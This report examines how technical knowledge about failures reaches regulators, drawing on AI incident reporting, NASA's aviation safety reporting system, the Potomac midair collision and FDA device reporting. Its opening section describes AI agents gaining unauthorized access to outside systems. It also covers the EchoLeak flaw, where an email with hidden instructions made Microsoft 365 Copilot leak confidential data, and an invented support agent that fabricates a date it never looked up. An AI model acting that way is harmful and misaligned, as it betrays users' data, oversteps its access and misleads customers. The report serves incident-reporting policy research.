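# How technical knowledge from practitioners reaches AI regulators and legislators

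## Who knows how AI agents fail, and why regulators struggle to learn it

People who write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) depend on technical knowledge held mostly outside government. Engineers, testers and security researchers learn how a system fails by building, attacking or repairing it, and they publish little of what they learn. This frontline technical knowledge reaches officials through standing channels such as reporting schemes, expert committees and calls for written comments. Many of the people who have it work for the companies that the rules would bind. Without their help, officials risk writing rules about a technology they do not understand, but relying on them risks producing rules that suit the companies.

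The difficulty is greater for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as running code, using accounts or sending messages, with limited supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, counted a product as an agent only if it could work with little oversight, pursue a broad objective through several steps of its own, change things in its surroundings as well as converse, and handle vague instructions across related tasks. An agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice usually does harm when a person acts on it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites recent cases in which agents from the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorized access to outside systems.

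### A failure that shows only in the logs

Suppose an online furniture shop uses an agent to handle return requests. A customer writes that the lamp she bought last month is broken. The agent queries the order database twice and gets an error both times because the database is busy. It then assumes that "last month" means more than 30 days ago and tells her that the return period has ended, although she bought the lamp 19 days earlier.

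If the customer complains to a consumer-protection agency, the official there sees a wrong answer from a chatbot and might propose a warning label or a minimum accuracy score. An engineer who opens the shop's log sees two error codes, then the line where the agent chose a date it had never looked up, and finds the same sequence in several hundred other Monday conversations. The engineer would want a rule that the agent must stop and hand over to a person when a lookup fails. An accuracy test run while the database is lightly used would not reveal the fault.

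The example is invented, but Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) describe a similar support agent in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, one that falls back on generic advice when it cannot reach the order history. They argue that an investigator needs activity logs (including the reasoning that the model writes out as it works), records of changes to the system's design, and details of the tools the agent used. Users have a little of this information, such as their account settings, but developers and the companies that deploy agents hold nearly all the rest. One real case they examine is EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that meant an email with hidden instructions could make it disclose confidential data. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, but the public notices left out the information an outsider would need to judge why the assistant complied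 or whether the fix was good enough.

Logs are also kept for a limited time. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that this period may end before anyone notices a slow-building attack. They also note that the Act's logging articles prescribe no specific fields for tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or delegation to other agents.

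Regulators can learn little about agent failures from public documents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index, and only four of the 30 agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and four companies sent substantive comments. It is even harder to learn about agents that a company uses only in-house. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which a regulator needs facts about such a system's computing power, capabilities and uses to show that a law covers it, but cannot require the company to disclose them until it has shown that the law applies.

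### What each holder has to lose

A developer's own staff know the most about how its agents fail, but they risk their jobs, and perhaps a lawsuit for breach of confidentiality, if they speak. Outside testers see some of the same material, but the developer sets the terms and may deny further access to a tester who embarrasses it. Security researchers who probe a product uninvited are more independent, but they see only the failures they can trigger from outside, and the company may threaten them with legal action.

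A company that deploys agents, like the furniture shop, has records of how people actually use them. Sharing those records could expose customers' data, show competitors how the product works and give evidence to anyone who wants to sue. The 23 experts from universities and industry whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted also worried that incident reports would leak data and that attackers would target the reporting system itself. People harmed by an agent often have the least to lose by speaking, but they also have the least information to share. The lamp's owner can prove that the answer was wrong but can't explain why the agent got it wrong.

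Even if practitioners were willing to talk, regulators would not learn everything they need. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the most relevant knowledge, such as how users behave and how firms tune a system once it is running, is local, tacit and hard to transfer from firm to state. Agencies struggle to recruit and keep specialists, and those who join still lack an insider's view of the company.

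### Regulators, legislators, rules and guidance

Legislators pass statutes, and regulatory agencies turn them into specific requirements and enforce them. In the United States, agencies generally write these requirements through notice and comment. They publish a proposed rule, take written comments from anyone, and must answer the significant ones before issuing the final text. *Why Study Public Participation in Bureaucratic Policymaking* cites estimates that agencies write more than 90 percent of legally binding federal policy, and they revise it far more often than Congress revises statutes. Congress has no equivalent duty to answer the people who write to it. Its members learn about technology from hearings, staff, lobbyists and private meetings.

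Agencies also issue guidance, which explains how they interpret the law or what practices they recommend but, unlike rules, does not bind companies. Some lawyers see guidance as a way to issue rules in all but name without notice and comment, while others see it as a useful service to people trying to comply. Jotwell's *New Form of Superior Agency Guidance Discovered Hiding in Plain Sight* gives both accounts. Guidance may be the quicker route for an engineer with a finding to pass on, but companies may decline to follow it.

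### Regulatory capture

The worry about relying on industry is known as regulatory capture. The best-known theory of it comes from the economist George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), though the article never uses the phrase. Stigler treated regulation as a product. Because government alone has the power to coerce, it can supply an industry with subsidies, barriers against new rivals, curbs on substitute goods, or fixed prices. In return, industries offer campaign money, jobs and help in getting out the vote. They tend to win because a rule that matters enormously to a firm may hardly affect any single voter. Stigler concluded that industries, as a rule, acquire their regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit.

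Stigler's evidence for regulatory capture was thin. In the 1930s, American states with short rail hauls, where trucks competed hardest with trains, set tighter limits on truck weights, and Stigler attributed this to the railroads' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, report the rival explanation that states with long hauls may have been thinly populated, so heavy trucks endangered fewer people there. The pattern is therefore consistent with both capture and regulation in the public interest. They also object that Stigler barely distinguished legislators from regulators, who have different incentives, and that he assumed private and public interests conflict when one rule can serve both.

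Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, apply a stricter test, under which capture occurs only when industry's influence on policymakers leads to a policy outcome against the public interest. An agency is therefore not captured when a company persuades it to adopt a good rule, or when it mistakenly adopts a bad rule that no company sought.

The test is clear but hard to apply, as their own study showed. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with mostly American AI policy experts: congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation, and only harm prevention came up in nearly every interview. People who disagree about what the public interest is will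 also disagree about which outcomes violate it.

The interviewer then showed each expert a table of ways industry influences policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting, where companies steer which problems officials discuss and how they frame them, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13. Ten interviews raised academic capture, where company money shapes research that later informs policy, and nine raised information management, the selective sharing or withholding of facts. Industry's social and intellectual status and its influence on the media came up in seven each. The ready-made table and the absence of interviewees from companies probably shaped these answers. Even so, most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time. They feared weak rules, or none, more than rules designed to shut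 out competitors.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, look at a wider range of conduct. They compiled 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of which were Reuters stories from around three international AI summits. Their main addition is "elusion of law", in which companies disregard existing statutes or interpret them in self-serving ways. It was the second most common category, after the shaping of public debate. They also describe how governments contribute, as when officials repeat industry's framing or hold stakes in companies they oversee, and they list retaliation against whistleblowers and regulators as a separate mechanism. One argument they found in the coverage is that lawmakers do not understand the technology and companies are better placed to find problems.

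The 249 instances do not measure capture as Wei and colleagues define it. Birhane and colleagues say their data cannot link any mechanism to a regulatory outcome, and they drew 25 of the 100 articles from a set they had collected because it dealt with the subject. Classifying the conduct also took a lot of judgment. Before discussing their differences, the two readers of each article chose identical mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

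### Information capture, and the case for listening to industry

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), law professor Wendy Wagner defines information capture as the use of excessive information, deliberate or not, to gain control over a regulatory outcome. US law requires an agency to consider every comment but doesn't limit what participants may send, a gap Wagner calls "filter failure". Since a company may later challenge a rule in court over a detail the agency neglected, both the company and the agency add more material to the record. Groups with less money stop reading and drop out, leaving the agency with the concerns of those who remain. Wagner cites one US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule that drew 481 commenters and took 1,600 hours of staff time in a single week.

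Regulators' dependence on industry begins before the public sees a draft rule. Wagner reports that, in a preliminary study of EPA rules on hazardous air pollutants, the agency recorded an average of 153 contacts with industry per rule before the proposal, 9 with state and local regulators, and 0.7 with public interest groups. The law did not require the agency to record these contacts, so the true numbers may be higher.

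In AI, the problem seems to be too little information more than too much. Information overload came up in only one of Wei and colleagues' interviews, while information management came up in nine. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief from the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel also counts selective sharing as information capture, because officials who cannot evaluate claims themselves end up deciding on industry's data alone. Evidence from public comments is consistent with this. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from universities and civil society groups had more than twice as many citations as those from businesses, and the study found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information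 capture. But counting citations misses unpublished knowledge, such as what the furniture shop's engineer remembers about the Monday failures.

None of this is a reason to shut companies out. An EPA official quoted by Wagner wanted industry involved early because otherwise the agency writes rules from textbooks when "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially where it helps regulators learn about the technology. Von Knebel adds that perhaps only people close to the most advanced systems can anticipate new risks. Even a rule weakened by industry influence may be worth having. Von Knebel distinguishes strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, where the rule still helps the public but falls well short of what officials could have achieved.

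Practitioners often mix useful information with claims that serve their own interests. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing where a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked against cybercrime. They gave lawmakers useful information from real experience, but also made points that suited their employer. A listener without other sources cannot separate the two, so much depends on how the information reaches lawmakers.

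### Four questions about any channel

A reporting channel open only to companies gives regulators management's version of events, which may differ from what the engineer who has the log would report. The protection a channel needs also depends on who is reporting, since employees and companies risk different things. Anonymity may protect an employee but do nothing for a company that fears a fine. The usual protection for such a company is a safe harbor, a legal promise to spare those who report an event some penalty.

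Under notice and comment, an agency must answer significant comments. It has no duty to answer each submission to a request for information, which gathers evidence before any rule exists. Agencies can also answer comments without changing the rule. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

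The last question is who can independently check the speaker's claims. If the furniture shop reported its fault and called it rare, a regulator who wanted to test that claim would need someone with no stake in the answer, logs from several Mondays, and permission to run the agent again on a busy database.

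## Confidential reports from pilots: NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

On December 1, 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) flight 514 hit a mountaintop while descending through cloud towards Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. When the controller cleared the crew for the approach, they thought they could descend to 1,800 feet at once, but that minimum altitude applied only to a later part of the route. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, named the early descent as the probable cause in *Trans World Airlines, Inc. Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975). The captain had noticed a minimum of 3,400 feet on the chart, but he decided it did not apply because the airplane was not on the segment where the chart showed it, and he did not ask the controller. The NTSB found that another crew that questioned a similar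 clearance got further instructions and accepted a radar-guided approach.

Six weeks before the crash, a crew from another airline, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies as United, made the same mistake in the same place. According to *Early Warning*, the crew was flying in good weather and could see the mountain. United quickly warned its own pilots, but *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* notes that other airlines heard nothing. US Deadly Events' *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA* quotes the NTSB's regret that the incident had not been subject to "uninhibited reporting".

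The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, had already received a more general warning from both the Air Force and TWA that pilots might interpret "cleared for the approach" as permission to descend without restriction. But the FAA did not know about United's near miss, which would have supported the warning.

### Why the FAA gave the scheme to NASA

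After the crash, the NTSB recommended an incident reporting system, and the FAA started one in April 1975, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). But the FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licenses. Misreading a clearance often breaks a rule, so pilots who reported the mistake to the FAA were confessing to the agency that could punish them.

The FAA's head therefore turned to NASA, which neither enforced aviation rules nor investigated accidents. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) lists the four principles its researchers chose for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS): reporting would be voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, and the operator would be independent. The FAA agreed to pay for the system and to offer pilots an incentive to use it. According to the FAA's *NASA Reporting*, an advisory committee from across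 the industry also helped develop it. The system began operating on April 15, 1976.

The same problem arises outside aviation. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting in nine US industries and found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold people responsible for them. A voluntary scheme that sends reports directly to a regulator will fail if fear of fines keeps people from reporting. Wei and Heim suggest that AI may need separate systems for the two purposes.

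A weak point of the arrangement is that NASA depends on the FAA's money to run the program independently of the FAA. When the government asked for comments on the program in June 2025, some people worried about cuts, but *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* (Wiles) quotes an assurance that the review was routine.

### What happens to a report

In April 2024 a pilot landing at Reagan National Airport in Washington got a warning from the cockpit's collision-avoidance system of a helicopter about 300 feet below. The pilot never saw it, and air traffic control had not mentioned it. The pilot landed normally, then reported the event to ASRS and suggested timing approaches so that airplanes and helicopters would not cross paths over the river. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reprints the account.

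People can report online or on paper. The identification strip at the top of the form has the reporter's name and address. NASA staff stamp each report with the date of receipt, and two analysts read it within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. If a report describes a hazard that needs attention, they remove the identifying details and send an alert to an organization that can deal with it, such as the FAA or an airport. Urgent matters go out as alert bulletins and less urgent ones as "For Your Information" notices. Staff discuss some of these with the FAA in a monthly teleconference.

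Analysts combine reports of the same event and choose which ones to examine in detail. They keep only a broad category for the rest. They may telephone the reporter to clear up a point, but only while they still have the name. They then send the strip back to the reporter as proof of filing, delete all identifying data and destroy the original. The coded account goes into a public database, where NTSB investigators later found the helicopter reports.

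Because NASA destroys the original reports, it has no names to give to anyone who asks. But nobody can go back to the pilot with new questions or check whether the account was accurate.

### What the pilot gets in return

A federal regulation bars the FAA from using ASRS reports in enforcement actions. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, for instance from a controller, it will not fine the person or suspend their certificate as long as they meet the conditions in its advisory circular 00-46F, which NASA reproduces. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a criminal offense, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competency. The FAA must not have found the person in violation of aviation law in an enforcement action during the previous five years. Finally, the person must prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation,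 or of the date when they became aware of it or should have, and the returned strip serves as proof.

This protection is narrower than immunity. The FAA can still find that a violation occurred, and the circular's wording seems to rule out another waiver for five years after such a finding. According to NASA slides from 2017, the waiver does not cover air traffic controllers, who have a separate program. It also covers only the FAA's penalties, so it does not stop an airline from disciplining its own pilot.

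The waiver gives pilots a reason to report because the regulator could otherwise suspend their licenses. An engineer at an AI company has no such license. The threat to that engineer comes from the employer, so a similar waiver would not remove it.

### How much the reports have changed

ASRS has received over 2.3 million reports and now generally gets more than 10,000 a month, according to NASA. In 2023, the latest full year in NASA's program briefing, it received 106,087. Anyone in aviation may report, but pilots submit the most reports. In February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the 8,846 reports, while controllers sent 266 and mechanics 260.

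Alerts have not grown as fast as reports. In the system's first quarter, staff received 1,464 reports and issued 130 alert bulletins, and the FAA and others replied to 108 of them, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. In February 2026 staff issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 246 reports, compared with one for every 11 in the first quarter. It is unclear whether analysts have become more selective or pilots now report more routine slips to secure the waiver. ASRS has no operational authority, according to NASA's *Program Outputs*, so it depends on the recipients of its alerts to act.

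The clearest effects are small. In 2023 ASRS sent a notice about a navigation beacon called Gipper, where pilots circle while they wait to proceed. An FAA office replied that the pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for the circle and that it expected to have them corrected by October 5. Los Angeles airport answered another notice by promising to enlarge a painted X on a closed stretch of pavement and move it closer to the runway edge. NASA published each notice's number and the reply to it, so an outsider can follow the path from report to fix.

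The evidence linking ASRS reports to larger changes is weaker. NASA credits ASRS with "considerable" input into the 1981 sterile cockpit rule, which bans non-essential talk and tasks in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. That is plausible, since pilots can describe distractions that accident investigators may struggle to reconstruct. But the claim comes from the program's own anniversary newsletter, which does not cite the reports or explain how the FAA used them. NASA also claims a part in the origins of the collision-avoidance system that warned the pilot in April 2024, but gives no details.

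### Airline programs and pooled data

The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) fills the gap that the waiver leaves. Under ASAP, employees report to a program at their own airline or repair station. A committee of management, union and FAA representatives reviews each report and can order corrective action. If the committee accepts a report, the employer cannot use it to discipline the employee, and federal rules protect the report from public disclosure. The committee rejects reports that involve gross negligence, crime, substance abuse or deliberate falsification. Air traffic controllers have their own version, ATSAP.

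An ASAP report thus reaches people who can change a procedure the same week, but outsiders cannot read it. The two systems overlap because many airlines forward their ASAP reports to ASRS. According to NASA slides, 149 programs did so in 2010.

A third program, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), pools data across companies. Since 2007, airlines, manufacturers and others have voluntarily contributed safety reports and flight-recorder data. The MITRE Corporation removes identifying details and combines the data with FAA radar tracks. More than 250 organizations took part in 2024, including 45 airlines. The contributors tightly control the release of data. Even the NTSB can request data only about specific airline accidents, needs the approval of the ASIAS executive board, and has agreed to publish only what the board has reviewed and approved.

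### What the reports cannot measure

Reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports does not show how often something happens. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that users often treat the database as statistically valid when it is not. Trends are also hard to interpret, as the charter-flight industry shows. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counted 2,079 reports and presented the decline in volume as encouraging, but promised to check that "reporting fatigue" was not a factor, since reports may fall because flying is safer or because people have tired of filing them. In its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026), the foundation concluded that the data can direct attention to where risk is concentrated but cannot measure how much the risk has changed.

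Reporting can be nearly complete when an event is hard to miss. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. But two aircraft can pass close to each other without either crew noticing.

### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet was circling to land on runway 33, and the helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank. The NTSB calculated that a helicopter over the shoreline at 200 feet would be about 75 feet below an airplane on the normal glide path to that runway.

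In March 2025 the NTSB disclosed 15,214 "close proximity events" near the airport between October 2021 and December 2024, in which a commercial airplane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time", according to FlightGlobal (2025).

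According to the NTSB's final report, ASIAS analysts counted these events from radar data, not pilots' reports. The 15,214 events amounted to 1.6 percent of commercial flights at the airport. The count does not show how many pilots had the other aircraft in sight, which is an accepted way of keeping aircraft apart.

Far fewer cases had been reported. The NTSB found 33 ASRS reports of close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport in the 36 years to 2024, and about 18 a year in ASAP, while radar showed about 390 encounters a month at the wider distance. But the reports explained what was going wrong. Controllers described the strain of handling helicopters and arriving airplanes at the same time. One pilot who had swerved to avoid a helicopter about 400 feet above the ground blamed confusion over where aircraft should be when circling to runway 33. A tower supervisor reported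 a helicopter at 800 feet where the limit was 200.

In this case the regulator, the FAA, already had radar tracks, aviation's equivalent of the furniture shop's logs. But the branch of the FAA that runs air traffic control had not used them to count such encounters around airports, and the agency had no standard definition of one. After the crash, the estimates conflicted, Price (2026) told the NTSB's board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*.

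An FAA tool that automatically flagged risky encounters produced 874 alerts for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule and classified none of the alerts as a near midair collision. They did not normally look up the voluntary reports.

National comparisons were also misleading. Pilots near the airport received automated cockpit orders to take evasive action 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7. But cockpit systems do not issue these orders to airplanes descending below 900 feet, and jets bound for runway 33 crossed the helicopter route below that height.

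ASIAS analysts had used these orders to identify some collision risk near bridges upriver and downriver of the airport, but the same cutoff hid events closer to the airport. The pilots' and controllers' unions both told investigators that the safety data they had seen did not indicate a higher risk of collision there. The Army did not take part in ASIAS, and its own near-miss database had no reports from the area. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off alarms in other cockpits, and one operator changed its procedures when it found out.

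The FAA had warnings besides the data, so it is not a reasonable defense that others missed the danger too. A group of controllers in the airport tower had been working on the problem since a near miss in the same place in 2013. They proposed moving or eliminating the section of Route 4 beside the airport and asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused to mark them, saying that the term referred to movement on the ground and that the chart's specification did not provide for it. The group had no formal mandate, and members recalled that senior managers did not explain why the route stayed where it was. The NTSB also found no evidence that the FAA had carried out the annual route reviews its own orders required.

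As in 1974, people who worked with the hazard had described it directly to the FAA. Confidentiality would not have helped them, because they had already spoken openly and had not received an answer.

Some staff kept quiet out of fear. A former quality-control specialist at the tower, who contacted the NTSB after she retired, told investigators that managers discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad", and that she faced retaliation for raising concerns. Other controllers said they were comfortable using their confidential program, and they filed 520 reports about the airport between 2011 and 2023. Only 26 of those were about close calls between airplanes and helicopters.

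Immediately after the collision, the FAA restricted flights around the airport, and in March 2025 it removed the section of Route 4 beside the airport from the charts. The NTSB has since recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively, promptly tell everyone involved when one happens, and publish a database of encounters and their locations. People outside the FAA could use such a database to see where encounters were accumulating and ask what the agency was doing about them.

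## When reports pass through the manufacturer: medical devices and the Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots who report to NASA are reporting to an agency that neither employs nor punishes them. When a medical device injures a patient, the hospital usually reports it to the manufacturer, which passes the report on to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the regulator of medical devices. The FAA went further with Boeing and let the company's own employees judge whether parts of its airplanes met the safety rules. In both arrangements, regulators get the knowledge of people close to the product only through a company that may have reasons to hold it back.

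### Who has to tell the FDA

Suppose an infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a vein, gives a patient too much and seriously injures her. Under the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, the hospital has 10 working days to tell the pump's maker. It has to tell the FDA only if it does not know who the maker is. The maker then has 30 calendar days from learning of the injury to tell the FDA, so the agency may not hear about it until six weeks after the event. The FDA can hear sooner if the patient dies, because the hospital must then tell it as well as the maker. A maker that has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public has five working days to report.

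If a nurse notices the error in time and nobody is hurt, the hospital does not have to tell anyone. The manufacturer must report a malfunction it learns of if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Reports of near misses, which make up much of what pilots send to NASA, therefore depend on busy hospital staff choosing to make them. Clinicians can also report directly to the FDA through a voluntary program called MedWatch.

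Manufacturers file more than 95 percent of the reports in the FDA's public database, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025). They also do the first sorting, because they must evaluate every complaint they receive and decide whether the FDA needs to know about it. A good argument for this is that a hospital may see one pump fail once, while the maker hears from many hospitals and can take the pump apart. But the maker also has the most to lose if a pattern becomes public.

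### Reports that doctors could not see

Douglas Kwazneski was helping to remove an appendix in Pittsburgh when the surgical stapler, which cuts and seals tissue, locked up. He searched the FDA's public database for similar failures and found none. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

In March 2019, KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* explained why his search had failed. The FDA had exempted some makers of staplers and of about 100 other devices from filing individual public reports on certain problems, and they sent summaries to an internal database instead. In 2016, makers filed 84 public reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions and nearly 10,000 malfunction reports that only the FDA could read. Since 2016, at least 1.1 million incidents involving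 exempted devices had gone into the internal database.

The program began because reviewers were overworked. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official, recalled that about 15 people were reviewing thousands of reports a month, many of them so alike that the work was "mind-numbing". He proposed that manufacturers send a spreadsheet of familiar problems every few months, so that reviewers could look for sudden increases. Shuren, then head of the FDA's device center, gave much the same reason in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*. He counted 108 exemptions since 1997 and said they had freed staff to look for new risks.

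That may have been a sensible way to use 15 reviewers, but nobody outside the FDA could check whether the familiar problems were still as small as assumed. Robert Califf, a former head of the agency, told KFF Health News that he had never heard of the program. Neither had a biomedical engineer who advised hospitals on which equipment to buy. Christine Posin, who used to manage a device company, pointed out that a sales representative could show a doctor a printout of the public reports and leave out the rest.

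The FDA also created other exemptions. Under one of them, makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports the pelvic organs, could file a single public injury report with a spreadsheet attached for the FDA. One of these spreadsheets listed 1,175 patients who had alleged injuries in lawsuits, but they appeared in MAUDE as one report.

The FDA started to revoke exemptions in 2017 and required the remaining companies to file a public summary each quarter, but it still accepted more than 190,000 injury reports through the old program in the first nine months of 2018, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*. In June 2019 it revoked the last 13 makers' exemptions and released the data back to 1999. KFF Health News put the total at 5.7 million reports, and ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports* put it at more than 6 million. The program was supposed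 to exclude deaths except for some involving older heart valves, but the data included 176 deaths, about a third of which did not fit that exception, according to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database*.

S. Lori Brown, an FDA official, published an article in 2004 that counted more than 5,100 stapler reports in the hidden database's first 28 months. As with the helicopter route over the Potomac, the regulator had the evidence but did not act on it until the danger became public. The FDA began reviewing stapler safety soon after the 2019 article and later placed staplers under stricter oversight. Makers of eligible devices can still report malfunctions in quarterly summaries, but these now go into the public database and may not include deaths or serious injuries.

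### Late reports and missing dates

In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) examined how well makers keep to the 30-day deadline. For each report, they compared the day the maker said it had learned of the event with the day the FDA received the report. They covered 4,432,548 reports that the FDA received from 3,028 makers between September 2019 and December 2022.

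Makers filed 71 percent of the reports on time, 4.5 percent between one and six months after learning of the event, and 9.1 percent more than six months after. The late reports included 1,004 deaths. About 600,000 reports were demonstrably late. BMJ Group's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, opens with a larger figure of more than 1.2 million, but that total includes 685,094 reports with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time.

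Three makers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. Among reports with valid dates, makers were late with 22.4 percent of those on the highest-risk devices, such as many implants, and 6.9 percent of those on the lowest-risk ones. Most reports arrive on time, so companies can evidently meet the deadline.

The study cannot show why the late reports miss the deadline. Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory* (2025) gives explanations ranging from deliberate withholding to the time it takes to verify an event. The study also cannot detect a manufacturer that enters a false date or never reports. MedTech Dive gives the example of Philips, which recalled more than 15 million breathing machines in 2021 because their sound-damping foam was breaking down. Journalists found that the company had accumulated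 thousands of reports before it notified the FDA. Everhart and colleagues want the FDA to send warning letters and follow up on them, because companies that see no penalty may conclude that the deadline is optional.

### What the reports leave out about AI devices

AI-enabled devices raise a further problem because their typical faults may not look like events. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, matched 823 such devices to the public reports filed on them between 2010 and 2023. They found 943 reports, 594 of them about two products: a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. They point out that this does not show that these products are bad, because nobody knows how often people used them and their makers may report more diligently.

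The reports also lacked basic information. None gave the location of the event, 32 percent lacked its date, and 30 percent lacked the reporter's occupation. For devices in general, 22 percent of reports lacked the date and 13 percent lacked the occupation. Only two reports involved deaths, and in both the manufacturer had recorded the death as unrelated to the device. In another report, a heart test wrongly gave a patient a clean result. The manufacturer filed it as an injury, then traced the mistake to a human analyst rather than the software.

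Better forms would help with gaps like these, but not with errors that appear only across many patients. If a program estimates that a patient has an 80 percent chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the program may still be working correctly, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 100 patients that same estimate and only 30 of them have the disease, the program is badly wrong, but no single case proves it. Nor can a single case prove that a tool has become less accurate since a hospital's mix of patients changed, or that it works less well for one ethnic group. And doctors who find a tool useless may just ignore it, so they have no reason to file a report. The furniture shop's return agent has a similar problem, because each wrong refusal looks like a one-off until someone counts how many happened on Mondays.

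Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the reports in MAUDE and the safety notices published by regulators in 18 European countries for 903 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. They found nothing for 826 of the devices, though some matches may have failed because the search relied on product and company names. Companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, and 22 of those were among the 826, so an official watching only these two sources would have missed about half of the recalled devices.

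Near misses are rare in the reports as well. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports on devices that use machine learning, of which 16 percent described actual harm and 4 percent near misses.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers update the FDA every quarter on changes to a device's training data and on where and for whom it is being used. This would address errors that no individual report can show, but manufacturers would still be describing their own products. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues use the FDA's system as one model for AI in general. They would require AI developers to report a narrow set of severe events and let users report others voluntarily. They argue that a duty triggered by an actual event leaves companies less discretion than periodic self-assessment does. The record of device reporting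 suggests that companies would still have considerable discretion, because they decide whether an event counts, what caused it and when they learned of it. Voluntary reports from users would then matter more than their share of the total suggests, because they alone do not depend on the company's judgment.

### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its maker has to show the FAA that the design meets the safety rules. The FAA doesn't check everything itself, so it authorizes some Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, to examine designs and find on its behalf that they comply. Boeing pays these employees, but the FAA relies on them to look after the FAA's interests. Under this delegation, their findings count as the FAA's own, which gives their judgment more weight than any report could.

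The fullest account of how delegation worked on the 737 MAX is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that drew on about 600,000 pages of records, two dozen official interviews and information from whistleblowers.

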